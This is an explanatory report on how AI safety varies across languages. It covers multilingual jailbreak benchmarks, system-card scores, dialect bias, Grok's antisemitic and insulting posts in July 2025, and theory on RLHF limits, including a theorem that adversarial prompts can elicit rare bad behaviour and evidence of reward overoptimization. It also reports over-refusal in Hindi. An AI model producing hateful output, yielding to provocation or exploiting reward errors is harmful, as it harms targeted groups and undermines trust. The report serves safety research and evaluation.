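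### Government institutes test ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that government institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union ran together. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using trick instructions to get past a model's safeguards). The exercise had no category for hate speech or insults, so its results are only indirect evidence about offensive output.

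People translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, and native speakers judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other; the institutes did not reveal which was which. The rate was usually slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of English for both models.

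Some differences between models and between categories are larger than the averages show. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A developer could therefore learn little about a particular model or kind of request from a single figure for "safety in Kiswahili".

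The native speakers also noticed failures that a count of refusals would miss. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then partial instructions for the harmful act. In Telugu, a model answered a question about a Yokohama resident's family with an incoherent story about a film star, partly in English, which disclosed nothing private but was useless to the person who asked.

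The institutes based their results on one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. The test material also differed between languages. The Cantonese set had only 148 prompts and did not cover jailbreaking, the category with the weakest results in other languages. This may help explain why the Cantonese results were about as good as the English ones.

### Models that do worse in English

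In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a larger study of closed models, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested each model with up to four settings for how randomly it chooses words, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, giving about 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 graded.

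Harmful-response rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest rate in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often followed the older pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

The count of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because the 16 Grok configurations appear to come from only four models and the four DeepSeek configurations from one. DeepSeek's overall rates were also all close to 3%, so no language is likely to be much worse than another.

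Zhang and colleagues checked whether the models seemed safer in low-resource languages only because they had not understood the request. They had a model check Grok's safe answers for signs of incomprehension, which appeared in 2.2% of cases. After correcting for this, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than every low-resource language. The researchers also read 300 answers themselves and found requests that received detailed compliance in English but short refusals in other languages.

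They then repeated the test on a different dataset, XSafety, with 53 of the configurations. Again, 22 did worst in English, but this group had eight more OpenAI configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal is not limited to one dataset. The result also suggests that the reversal depends partly on the prompts, and that one test cannot establish which language a model is least safe in.

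The study offers no firm explanation. The MultiJail prompts may work best in English because English speakers wrote them, although the researchers consider this unlikely. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.3 70B also gave more unsafe answers in English than in translation.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A harmful-response rate does not reveal why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time. They model the probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ as

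$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

All symbols except the logistic function $\sigma$ have new meanings here. $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero.

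Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, a model's robustness is 1, and a prompt's difficulty is −1.5. In English, the probability of a safe answer is $\sigma(2.5)$, or about 92%. If Swahili adds 0.2 to the difficulty for the language and 0.8 for this prompt, the probability falls to $\sigma(1.5)$, or 82%. A second model with the same robustness but a $\delta$ of 1.5 in Swahili would answer the Swahili prompt safely 95% of the time, more often than the 92% in English. Grok's $\delta$ was mostly positive outside English.

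$\tau$ is the most useful value here because it identifies requests that become harder to handle in a particular language. It tended to be higher for physical subjects, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination. This is mildly encouraging for stopping models from producing hateful content, but people translated the requests from English, so the result doesn't cover insults that originated in another language.

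Models that refused one kind of harmful request also tended to refuse the others. This partly supports using general tests like the joint exercise as a rough guide to how models handle requests for hate speech. The training experiments with MSafeTemp showed that this support does not extend to toxic wording.

### Anthropic's scores by language

Developers can test their own models on more prompts than outsiders can, but they rarely publish results by language. The newest Anthropic system card with safety scores by language appears to be the one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a limited set of partners in April 2026. Anthropic tested the model in seven languages and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives harmful-response and over-refusal rates as percentages. The harmful-response rates are 100 minus the harmless-response rates that Anthropic published.

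| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful responses | Opus 4.6, over-refusal | Mythos Preview, harmful responses | Mythos Preview, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63 | 0.39 | 2.36 | 0.03 |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 1.09 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2.47 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.84 | 0.61 | 2.22 | 0.04 |
| Korean | 0.49 | 0.81 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.06 |

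Opus 4.6 gave harmful responses about four times as often in English as in Hindi, but it refused harmless requests almost three times as often in Hindi as in English. Its lower rate of harmful responses in Hindi therefore looks more like extra caution than better judgement. For Mythos Preview, both rates vary little between languages. Its higher overall rate of harmful responses comes almost entirely from questions about illegal drugs.

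All seven languages have plenty of text available, so the table includes no language with little available text, such as Swahili. The scores also combine every area of Anthropic's usage policy, and the card does not report results for hateful content separately for each language.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers the same seven languages but gives only a combined score. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmful. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, the rate fell to 0.47%, but over-refusal rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and that many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

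A combined score can hide a problem with one kind of content in one language. The Fable 5.1 test covers 16 policy areas. If every area and language counted equally, a model that failed an extra 10% of the hate-speech prompts in Hindi would lose about 0.09 percentage points overall. That drop would be too small to notice, since the published margin of error for the model without a system prompt is 0.73 points. Adding two columns to a table would reveal the problem.

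Anthropic published another card in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noticed some decline on its harmlessness measures but suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong. It is hard to tell from summary scores alone whether that is so.

### Translation errors can push results either way

Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate the MultiJail translations. About 11% of the 945 prompts had notable problems, even though native translators had produced them. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A model has no reason to refuse a question about warming a car, but answering could lower its score on a scale that treats refusal as the safest response. Other errors can make a model look safer, because a prompt that has lost its harmful meaning can lead to a harmless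 answer.

Across the whole dataset, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Bad translations are therefore unlikely to explain the main results, but they can distort results for individual prompts. The native speakers also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of $\tau$, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of those 12 used racial slurs specific to the United States, which may mean little to a Thai reader even in a perfect translation.

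The English originals in MultiJail also have problems. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card online, which it is useful for a model to answer.

Laws also differ from place to place. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether models would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team that judged the Cantonese answers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada. A similar problem would arise with hate speech, because some statements are crimes in one country but lawful in another.

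### Judges and classifiers that miss harm

In the joint exercise, the LLM judge and native speakers disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The Japanese figure is larger than the whole gap between languages that the exercise measured. Some disagreements could cancel out in an average, but an institute relying on the judge alone could not have known whether they did.

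Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge approved the answer, but the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

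The Cantonese reviewers found that the judge accepted answers encouraging a malicious idea as long as they contained no detailed steps. This rule might work for questions about making weapons, but it is a more serious weakness for offensive language, because an insult doesn't need instructions. Such a judge could approve an essay full of contempt for an ethnic group.

The models often avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where the reviewers said a flat rejection would seem rude. A judge may undercount refusals in these languages if it relies on phrases such as "I can't help with that" to identify them.

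GPT-5.2 did much better as a judge in the study by Zhang and colleagues, agreeing with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300 answers. The requests were simpler than the joint exercise's jailbreaking prompts, and GPT-5.2 is a newer judge. Native speakers evaluated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, but evaluators read those in the other non-English languages through Google Translate, which can hide rudeness. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.2 recognises open compliance with a harmful request, but much weaker evidence that it recognises a rude form of address in Javanese.

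Classifiers are cheaper than LLM judges, but their performance varies more between languages than their lists of supported languages suggest. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes classifiers that cover 17 and 119 languages but rely heavily on training data machine-translated from English. It also describes a test of hate-speech detection in Southeast Asia, in which accuracy was lowest in Tagalog and the detectors had persistent trouble with hate speech that uses no openly hateful words.

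A newer classifier, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English but 22.2% in Hindi. Such a difference could make a model appear safer in the language where it is actually worse. If a model gave harmful responses to 10% of prompts in English and 11% in Hindi, the classifier would find a rate of about 9.5% in English and 8.6% in Hindi, ignoring false alarms.

Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026, covers neither Turkish nor Persian. Researchers who switch to another classifier should check its error rate in each language they plan to test.

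### Prejudice that remains when the insults stop

A model can avoid slurs and still treat people unfairly because of how they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Without mentioning race, they gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English. Many of the texts were matched in meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives, jobs and court verdicts.

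The models linked African American English with negative words such as "lazy" and "dirty" and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. When the researchers gave them only a sentence by a defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases if it was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. In a second test, the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death for a defendant who had committed murder, and they chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

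When asked directly about African Americans, models trained with human feedback gave much more favourable descriptions than earlier models. Their prejudice against African American English did not decrease in the same way. Human feedback therefore widened the difference between how the models described African Americans and how they judged people who wrote in the dialect.

The form of the training data is a likely explanation. A rater can easily reject a racist remark. But if the model recommends work as a cleaner to one writer and as an architect to another, each answer may look reasonable by itself. The prejudice is visible only when someone compares answers to two different prompts, which is not part of the raters' task in ordinary preference data collection.

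*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), by Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, found similar prejudice in German. It tested newer models with both dialect texts and explicit statements that a person spoke a dialect. All the models associated dialect speakers with negative qualities, and this bias affected their decisions. Unlike in the study by Hofmann and colleagues, the models showed more bias when told that a person spoke a dialect than when given text in that dialect. This may be because developers have trained models to avoid open prejudice against African Americans but have paid little attention to speakers of Bavarian.

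*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) measured social stereotypes in English and Indian languages. Open models that write text showed more bias when prompted in Indian languages, which the paper attributes to safety training that worked mainly in English. Four closed models showed the strongest stereotypes in English, but they were embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers and do not write answers. The comparison therefore cannot show that closed chatbots are less biased in Hindi than in English.

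### Grok's posts in July 2025

The best-known case of a released chatbot producing offensive text in several languages involved xAI's Grok, which replied publicly on the social network X when users mentioned it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks in English, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the same time, it insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the country's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in Turkish, and used crude language in Polish about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians.

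xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. In an apology on July 12, the company blamed a change to the code around the chatbot and not the language model itself. It said that the change had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too ready to repeat the views in users' posts, including extremist ones. Among the instructions responsible, xAI listed one telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and another telling it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had earlier said that Grok was too eager to please users.

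The company responsible had an interest in describing the problem as a brief technical fault, but its explanation is plausible. An instruction to match a post's tone would lead Grok to reply abusively in abusive political threads, in whatever language people were using. InstructGPT also became more toxic when instructed to be. A system prompt cut Claude Fable 5.1's harmful-response rate by more than 90%, and Grok's case suggests that badly written instructions can have a comparably large harmful effect in every language at once.

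The incident shows that a few sentences of instructions could override whatever safety training Grok had received. This fits the evidence from models' internals that training suppresses offensive output without erasing the ability to produce it. The incident does not show that Grok's safety training was weaker in Turkish or Polish than in English, since the English posts were at least as offensive.

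Reuters reported on July 9, 2025 that a Turkish court had blocked access to some of Grok's posts after prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. Turkish authorities said the posts insulted Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would report xAI to the European Commission.

These responses treat different things as offensive. Most people would recognise a crude insult in any language, but Turkish law also gives the president special protection from insults, which politicians in many other countries do not have. As in the Thai example about the monarchy, a model trained to satisfy the court might also learn to avoid legitimate criticism.

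In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor added the posts to an existing investigation of X. A reader has to know the history to see what is wrong with the claim, which contains no swearwords or obvious insults. A toxicity classifier that relies on swearwords could easily give it a low score.

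### Why benchmarks and incidents give different pictures

The joint exercise, the study by Zhang and colleagues and Anthropic's tests all left out Turkish and Polish. The joint exercise also did not test for hate speech. Zhang and colleagues tested Grok through a developer interface rather than through its X account, which had its own instructions, so their study could have missed the problem even if it had included Polish.

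Public incidents can reveal failures that researchers' tests miss. Millions of people use the finished product, with all its instructions and filters, in every language they speak, and they try requests that researchers would not think of. When the model produces something offensive, readers who know the language can explain why it is offensive. A developer can turn each confirmed case into a new test prompt and check whether a correction made in English also works in the other languages.

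An incident doesn't show how often a model fails. If a chatbot posts a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is insulting, it will produce about 100 insults a day, any of which could make the news. A test of 700 prompts with the same failure rate would find no insults 93% of the time, so the news reports and the clean test result could both be accurate.

Whether an incident is reported also depends on who sees it. A large audience and an active press made Grok's Turkish posts a national controversy within hours. If a chatbot insults someone privately in Twi, probably nobody outside the conversation will hear of it. A lack of reported incidents in a language is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe in it.

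A targeted audit can fill part of the gap by examining one subject in much more detail than a general benchmark. In July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, an advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 800 answers from four chatbots to questions about antisemitism in English and in Persian, a language that Perspective API does not cover. If the League divided the answers evenly, it had 100 per chatbot in each language. With failure rates around 20%, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points between a chatbot's results in the two languages could then be due to chance.

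The League also takes positions on disputed questions, such as when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic, so its own standards could affect the results. Researchers can reduce this effect by publishing the questions and answers and having Persian speakers with different political views grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. They could use the same method for Turkish or Polish, with questions based on the posts that caused the complaints in 2025.

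## What theory says can be guaranteed

Nobody can test a model on every prompt in every language, and the mathematics of RLHF rules out the simplest proof that training has removed some kind of offensive output. Even perfect training on the usual objective leaves every insult with some probability. Weaker guarantees are possible, but they hold only for certain prompts or for a particular measure of harm.

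### Why the best possible model can still produce an insult

A short derivation shows where the exact solution to the RLHF objective comes from. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The reward $r_\phi$ equals $\beta\log e^{r_\phi/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm. Collecting terms gives

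$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the same result and describe RLHF as an attempt to approximate $\pi^*$.

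The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so the best model gives a response zero probability only if the reference model already did. This almost never happens, because language models calculate probabilities with a function that gives every token a positive probability.

Suppose the reference model gives an offensive reply 1% of the time, and the reward model scores every offensive reply 5 points below every acceptable one. With $\beta=1$, ideal training multiplies the odds of an offensive reply by $e^{-5}$:

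$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{-5}\approx 0.000068$$

This is a probability of about 0.007%. In ten million replies, the model would still produce roughly 680 offensive ones, down from 100,000.

The 5-point gap is an assumption about the reward model, and it could be much smaller in a language the reward model handles badly. The table shows the expected number of offensive replies in ten million for several gaps.

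| Score gap in favour of acceptable replies | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 680 | 5 |
| 1 | 37,000 | 14,000 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| −1 | 270,000 | 690,000 |

Weakening the penalty makes the language model much less offensive when the reward model scores insults lower than inoffensive text, but more offensive when it scores them slightly higher. A developer who chooses $\beta$ using only English results could therefore make the model more offensive in another language without noticing.

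Real training only approximates this optimum, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as an idealised calculation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward that any method could reach at each level of KL divergence. On a safety task, PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well short of this maximum, while sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score came close. The formula therefore does not set an upper limit on how often a real model produces offensive text.

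### Ways to reach zero

Without the KL penalty, an insult's probability could fall to zero. But Korbak and colleagues point out that the model that maximizes reward would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. It would give the same reply to everyone who sent the same prompt.

They also describe a target for a model that must never curse:

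$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,b(y)$$

Here $b(y)$ is 0 if the response contains a curse and 1 otherwise, and $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is like giving every response that contains a curse a reward of minus infinity and leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. A trained network may only approximate this target, but a filter that discards any response containing a curse and samples another can match it exactly.

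This guarantee is only as good as the definition of a curse. A word list can ensure that no listed word appears, but when Gehman and colleagues blocked a list of slurs and swearwords, GPT-2's toxicity probability barely fell. A classifier can recognise more kinds of abuse but makes mistakes. At its measured error rates, for example, *HaloGuard 2.0* would let through about 31 of the 680 offensive replies in English and about 151 in Hindi.

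Rules for choosing the next token can also reduce the probability of some outputs to exactly zero. Some developers exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some rare insults impossible. But this makes the remaining tokens slightly more likely, so a fairly common insult can become more common. If the model instead always picks the most likely token, it gives one fixed reply to each prompt, and that reply is either offensive every time or never.

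### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that making a behaviour rare gives limited protection against a user who chooses prompts to provoke it. They treat a language model's probability distribution as a mixture:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

$\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved part with weight $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a better-behaved part. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved part averages no more than some negative number $\gamma$. Under the theorem's assumptions, for any small number $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

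$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much the two parts differ per sentence. Because $\alpha$ appears inside a logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only $6.9/\kappa$ sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ at 5 to 20 for the behaviours they studied in Llama models, so the extra protection would be less than two sentences.

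Other common precautions also raise the limit without removing it. Under some further assumptions, a system prompt that asks for good behaviour raises the limit roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Sampling $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n/\kappa$ sentences to the limit.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The ill-behaved part must stay ill-behaved on average after every prompt. This is doubtful for insults, since people who are abusive in an argument may be polite when asked about train times. The two parts must also remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, although Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker version of this condition is enough.

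Wolf and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Splitting a model into two parts is only one way to describe it, and they could not extract the parts from a real model, so their experiments substituted models fine-tuned to behave badly. Real behaviour is harder to score than the theory assumes. The theorem covers only the model's next sentence. It does not cover methods that change the model's internal calculations while it writes, or a separate filter that blocks the finished reply.

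In their experiments, the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 lost its good behaviour after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. The experiments tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are relevant to offensive output, but not slurs. The researchers also conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to separate from good behaviour, which would cancel some of the benefit.

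The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a model is safe from deliberate provocation just because it rarely misbehaves. It does not prove that every real model will produce every insult, or estimate how often ordinary users will see one. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, still treats it as an open question whether harmless behaviour can be mathematically guaranteed.

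### How training magnifies errors in the reward

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error $e(x,y)$. The best model for that score multiplies each response's probability by an extra factor of $\exp(e(x,y)/\beta)$ before rescaling. If the reward model overrates an insult by 2 points, this factor is about 7 when $\beta=1$ and about 55 when $\beta=0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor.

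Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model trains harder against an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters to label pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

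The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even though the language model was still improving according to the smaller reward model. This is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the true gain approximately followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and the amount of data. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, the gain peaks when $d$ is about 7.4 and has disappeared by the time $d$ reaches 20.

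The KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve, as stopping early would have done, but it did not raise the true score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-type methods well, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

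Small datasets make over-optimisation more likely. Reward models of every size that Gao and colleagues tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2qM)\}}$$

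Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt is $q$, which reflects how informative a comparison for one prompt is about others. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training cannot raise the limit, but it can still exploit the reward model's errors. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts.

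Neither study compared languages, and both used labels from a reward model instead of people. Still, the formula suggests why errors matter most where labels are few. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons in English and 1,000 in Hindi, and nothing carries over between them. With $q$ set to 1 for simplicity, the English data support a divergence of about 12.2 and the Hindi data only about 7.6. A penalty that works well for English could allow too much training in Hindi.

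This difference would be smaller if some of the training carried over between languages, as it probably does for Korean, where English-trained reward models judged safety well. The danger is greater in languages such as Igbo and Kamba, where Shen and colleagues' reward model did no better than guessing.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging the scores of $n$ reward models reduces the harm from reward errors in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four reward models would roughly halve it. But the proof assumes that the errors cancel out on average. If a developer trains all the reward models on the same English data, they may all miss the same Tamil caste insult, and averaging would not correct that.

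### What a clean test establishes

Testing can put a limit on the failure rate without any theory of how the model works. If the model fails on a proportion $p$ of prompts, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher than this, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

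A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. That still allows up to 30,000 offensive replies in ten million. The developer would need about 44,000 tests without a failure to establish a rate as low as the 0.007% in the earlier example.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those that users will send. Ten paraphrases of one request provide less information than ten different requests, and a user trying to provoke the model does not choose prompts at random. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, as GPT-4 seems to have done on the Aya prompts, the limit for 1,000 tests doubles to 0.6%.

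The limit also applies only to the language of the test. In an English test, $p$ is the English failure rate, and the calculation does not include the Hindi rate. Failure rates can differ widely between languages. Olmo-3.1-32B had no failures on Neuwinger and colleagues' 200 English prompts, which puts its English failure rate at no more than about 1.5%, but it failed on 13.7% of the translated prompts.

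Splitting one test across many languages gives only a weak guarantee for each. If a developer divides 1,000 prompts equally among 20 languages and finds no failures, each language has only 50 clean results, so at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. With 1,000 clean results in every language, each limit would fall to 0.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 limits is wrong can be well above 5%. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits of 0.3% at once, the developer would need about 2,000 clean results per language, or 40,000 in total.

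### Limiting the average cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to build a safety limit into training itself. They asked raters to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe. They then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model, $C_\psi(x,y)$, on the harmlessness rankings and the labels. The cost model gives harmful responses higher scores. Unlike an ordinary reward model's score, its score has a meaningful zero, because training on the labels pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

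Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues explain that this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C_\psi(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

The developer sets the number $d$ to make the limit stricter or looser. During training, the algorithm multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

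A model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still produce a terrible reply. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is within the limit when $d$ is zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses this by comparing the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, so that many mild replies cannot so easily offset a few extreme ones.

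After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human raters. This is a large improvement, but the method does not guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average cost. The cost model used in the last round also gave the wrong safe or unsafe label to about one response in seven.

### A limit with a stated confidence

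Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a statistical test. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a deliberately strict cost limit. The trained model then answers the $m$ prompts they set aside, and the procedure calculates an upper estimate of its average cost:

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}$$

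$\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers' costs. The number $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $\delta$, the risk of error that the developer accepts. It is about 1.28 when $\delta$ is 10% and $m$ is large. The procedure returns the model only if $U$ is no higher than the developer's limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 test prompts, $U$ is about −0.04 and the model passes. With 400, $U$ is about 0.09 and the same model fails. For a language with few test prompts, the procedure may therefore fail to approve a model that is within the limit.

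The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a probability $\delta$ of returning a model whose average learned cost is above the limit. With $\delta = 0.1$, this does not mean that a returned model is at least 90% likely to be within the limit. If training only produced models slightly above the limit, the test could still pass nearly 10% of them, and all of those would be above the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues found no failures in 30 trials with $\delta$ set to 10%. By the same calculation as for test prompts, 30 clean trials put the failure rate at no more than about 10%, which is just enough to support the claim. But the trials used resampled versions of the same data, so they were not fully independent.

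The proof assumes that the average harmfulness score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee can weaken as users change how they write. Switching to a new language is a much larger change, so a developer who wants this guarantee for Hindi has to run the test on Hindi prompts.

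Hindi prompts alone would not be enough, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the terms that Dai and colleagues had added for safe and unsafe labels. Comparisons determine only the differences in cost between responses to the same prompt, so the cost model could score every response to a Hindi prompt 3 points lower with the same training loss. A language model could then pass the Hindi test even if its replies were insulting. Labels from Hindi speakers could correct this by setting the zero point of the cost scale for Hindi, provided that the speakers recognise the insults that matter in Hindi.
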